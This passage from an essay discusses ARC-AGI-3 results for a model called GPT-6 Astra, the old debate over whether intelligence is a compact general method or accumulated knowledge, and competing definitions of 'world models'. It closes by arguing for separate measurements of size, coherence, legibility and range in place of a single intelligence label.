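| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Under 1%, leading models in March 2026 | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* analyses an earlier model, which appeared in September 2026. The ARC Prize foundation had asked about 500 members of the public to play the test's games. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it needed about half as many. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games.

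Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it to write itself notes on where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs, such as separate ones for finding a path, fighting and predicting patrols in a maze with guards. A very large network can therefore build a small, explicit model of an unfamiliar game, which weakens any claim that a large store of knowledge prevents efficient learning.

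The score depended on how the model's memory worked. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Chollet had defended such settings before Astra's release, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers them fair if nobody developed them for the test and every user can have them. People also remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher score seems the better comparison.

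Astra's intelligence is harder to judge by Chollet's own formula. The number of actions measures experience in the game, but the formula also counts relevant knowledge from before it, and nobody knows how much of that Astra had. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a way to acquire a lot of it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like those in the test, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on the earlier puzzles, the model used the correct colour for each number although nobody had told it the code, so it had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material.

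The designers tried to prevent this by making the hidden games unlike the public ones. They checked novelty with a form of description length, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. This test is lenient, because two games with 1,000-line solutions would pass even if a joint program took only 1,100 lines, which would mean they shared most of their solution. General experience of such games could still help a great deal. It could also help the human players, who had years of practice with objects and perhaps with video games.

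In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (January 2026) argued that AI systems reason well only in areas their training covers, while human reasoning "is not similarly bound to knowledge". They called for new ways to separate knowledge from reasoning. Astra's results weaken the claim about AI, at least for games of this kind. The claim about people was always doubtful, since the nurse with the confused patient reasons well on the ward because of years of experience there, and would reason less well about a failing reactor.

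The same report describes the strongest evidence that puzzles of this kind need little stored content. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle, to find the shortest description of it. Compression, along with whatever knowledge of grids its designers built in, was enough to solve 20% of the puzzles in a public part of ARC-AGI-1, but nobody has reached the top scores that way. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

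### Method or content

The dispute over whether intelligence has a short description is older than any of these tests. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, guessed that building it might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects". He expected the discoveries to come first and produce a theory that people could understand and then apply through engineering. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, describing it as a collection of tools that each evolved for a particular job.

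Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, concluded that the evidence weakly favours the view that intelligence relies on an understandable method rather than a collection of special tricks. If it were a collection of tricks, they argued, adding more of the same brain tissue should not help, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. But brain size correlates with intelligence among people, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it is fairly easy to evolve. Some evidence points the other way, because human societies became more capable not only through general methods such as science but also through a long accumulation of particular techniques, such as potato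 farming.

The correlation with brain size fits either view, because a bigger brain can also store more facts. The separate evolution of learning is better evidence for a simple learning rule, but it has no bearing on how much an animal must then learn.

Michael Nielsen's essay *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* describes an experiment on ferrets. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's team reported rerouting the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part developed a rougher version of a structure usually found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights in different directions. One learning rule may therefore serve both senses, though the tests of the ferrets' sight were crude. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky took an opposing view, pointing to the hundreds of brain regions with different structures and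 writing that "the trick is that there is no trick". Nielsen replied that different structures can arise from common principles, just as gravity explains the paths of both comets and planets.

Nielsen hoped for a simple algorithm but did not expect one of fewer than a thousand lines, or about 400,000 bits. He thought researchers should look for one anyway, because optimists try more things.

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, while arguing about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into method could make an enormous difference. He pointed out that evolution had little time to redesign the brain after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, yet only humans went to the Moon. Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mostly from many particular pieces of knowledge, and he admired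 Cyc for trying to collect them. He argued that humans pulled ahead because they could pass on what they learned, so each generation started with more knowledge than the last.

Evidence from language models partly supports both sides. The program that trains a model is tiny compared with the parameters it produces, as Yudkowsky's side might have hoped. But running the same program on a small collection of text produces a much less capable model, so the content matters, as Hanson said it would.

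Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case that intelligence is a general method in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose online supplement includes *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*. They argue that bees evolved to build hives and cannot build dams, but the brains that evolved while people chipped handaxes later designed nuclear reactors. No part of the brain evolved for reactors, so some general ability must explain both achievements. This is the best argument on that side. Hanson's side can answer that people with much the same brains lived for tens of thousands of years without designing a reactor, because they lacked the physics, so reactors required accumulated knowledge as well as general ability.

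The supplement also argues from the regularity of human behaviour. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke in the same words whenever a nurse comes in, so a stable calculation must produce it. And a mother predicts her child better than any formal model of the brain does, so human behaviour must have a structure that people can learn without simulating neurons. These examples show that behaviour has patterns, but not that the patterns are few, since the mother's predictions rest on years of knowing one child.

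Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there may be no complete short description of how a large language model works, because the same behaviour may come from a thousand different places inside it. They compare intelligence to fire. Chemists understand combustion but cannot predict which splinter of a log will become the first ember to float away. If they are right, the two sides are partly describing different things. A complete theory of learning might explain how the nurse came to know that the monitor reads low, but nobody could deduce from the theory alone that the monitor reads low.

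### What counts as a world model

Researchers agree even less about the term "world model". According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, reinforcement learning researchers usually mean a learned predictor of the next state and the reward. Others apply the term to video generators that produce realistic pictures but cannot show what an action would change. The survey would reserve the term "predictive world models" for the first kind and call the video generators simulators.

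*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) centres its definition of a world model on predicting the next state from a given state and action. *WorldFoundry* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires a system to keep a lasting record of the state of its surroundings, predict coherent changes and respond to actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, is more permissive and accepts any learned representation that captures enough of an environment to help with understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu adds that a policy can contain such a model implicitly, and Richens and colleagues use the term in the same way.

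*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) uses a definition from cognitive science, in which a world model represents the causes at work in a real process and preserves their structure, much as Craik proposed.

An ordinary person and a complete look-up table illustrate the differences. The table lists what follows every action in every state.

| Definition | Does a person pass? | Does the table pass? | Must the model be compact? |
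|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of the next state (*Agentic World Modeling*) | Yes, roughly, in familiar surroundings | Yes | No |
| Lasting state, coherent forecasts, response to actions (*WorldFoundry*) | Mostly, though people lose track of objects | Yes, if it also records the current state | No |
| Any useful learned representation (Zhu) | Yes | Yes, if the agent learned it | No |
| Information implicit in a policy (Richens and colleagues) | Yes, where the person reliably chooses well | Yes, if the agent plans with it | No |
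| Compressed model of the physical world (*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*) | Not on a strict reading | No | Yes |
| Causal representation that preserves structure (Yildirim and Paul) | Yes | Doubtful | Assumed |

The physical definition requires a model that can handle data from every sense, which would exclude someone blind from birth. The look-up table may not qualify as a world model under Yildirim and Paul's definition. It preserves the order in which states follow one another, but they also expect a world model to capture causes in an efficient form with few variables. They assume compactness more than they argue for it.

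Even definitions that leave out compactness imply a little of it, because nobody could build a lookup table for a large world. A screen in ARC-AGI-3 has 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours, which allows about 10⁴⁹³² different pictures. Anything that can play such games must be far smaller than a table with a row for each picture. But this is a very weak kind of compactness, which a network of a trillion bits also has, as would a brain that remembered every minute of its owner's life. Among these definitions, only the physical one, which requires compression, addresses whether a model is small compared with the experience it came from.

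### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul use their definition to distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A system has instrumental knowledge if it can do relevant tasks, including answering questions correctly. It has worldly knowledge only if it uses a world model to grasp what its answers are about. For example, a person who says it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball can usually imagine both attempts.

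GPT-4 answered the question correctly all ten times it was asked in 2023. When "ball" and "box" were replaced with "sphere" and "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. It may have been comparing how often such phrases occur together instead of considering the objects. Current models are much stronger, so the failure is weak evidence about them, but rewording a question is still a useful way to look for missing understanding.

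Yildirim and Paul allow that a system can have some of both kinds of knowledge. World models take a lot of computation to run, and a coarse one is often enough. Nobody needs to calculate the exact path of spilt water to predict whether it will run left or right. Yildirim and Paul suggest that language models learn as much about the world as helps them with their training tasks.

People also have instrumental knowledge without much of a model behind it. Lawson's cyclists could not draw a bicycle, and someone may know that a medicine helps with headaches without knowing how it works. Whether we count this kind of knowledge does not change how much an experienced doctor has stored. If only worldly knowledge counted, much of what the doctor knows would be excluded, including patterns learned from thousands of patients that no textbook explains. If instrumental knowledge counts as well, the look-up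 table contains a great deal of knowledge.

### One word or several measurements

"Intelligence" and "world model" cover so much that two results can both report progress on "world models" and have nothing in common. *Agentic World Modeling* points out that a computer vision researcher may judge a model by how its pictures look, while a reinforcement learning researcher may judge it by whether it helps an agent succeed. It would be clearer to report four things separately.

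Researchers should report a model's size in bits and include whatever else the system needs, such as a store of facts or a language model that wrote the rules. They can measure coherence by how often the model makes the same predictions after reaching the same situation by two different routes, and by how well it recovers from a detour. For legibility, they can report how much of the model a person can read and check. Legibility matters for safety, and Yildirim and Paul favour explicit world models partly because engineers could write limits on behaviour into them. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) finds that today's language-model agents instead keep fragments of a world model in their parameters, prompts, tools and control programs, where people struggle to inspect or update them.

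A model's range of use has to be tested separately. In ARC Prize's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and differ by about two points on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, one scores 72.4% and the other 2.6%. Different test set-ups may explain part of this gap, but nobody could have predicted it from the scores on the first two tests.

Reporting models in this way shows differences that the label "world model" hides. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge is about 1.6 million bits long, can be read law by law, is wrong about most frames, and is useful for one game. The network that learned shortest routes through Manhattan has far more parameters, nobody can read it, and it fails after a few detours.

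There is still a case for using the single word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for comparing any two agents. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which also has no single cause. People who run well tend to swim well too, so it is useful to call someone fit without listing every result. Scores on different intelligence tests correlate in the same way.

Comparing people by fitness works because human bodies are so alike. A dolphin swims far better than any person but cannot run, so "fit" is not much help in comparing the two. Machines vary at least as much. HRM-Text beat larger models at competition mathematics but not on an exam that depends more on facts. "Intelligent" can still be a useful summary for people, whose abilities tend to correlate, but separate measurements are more informative for machines.
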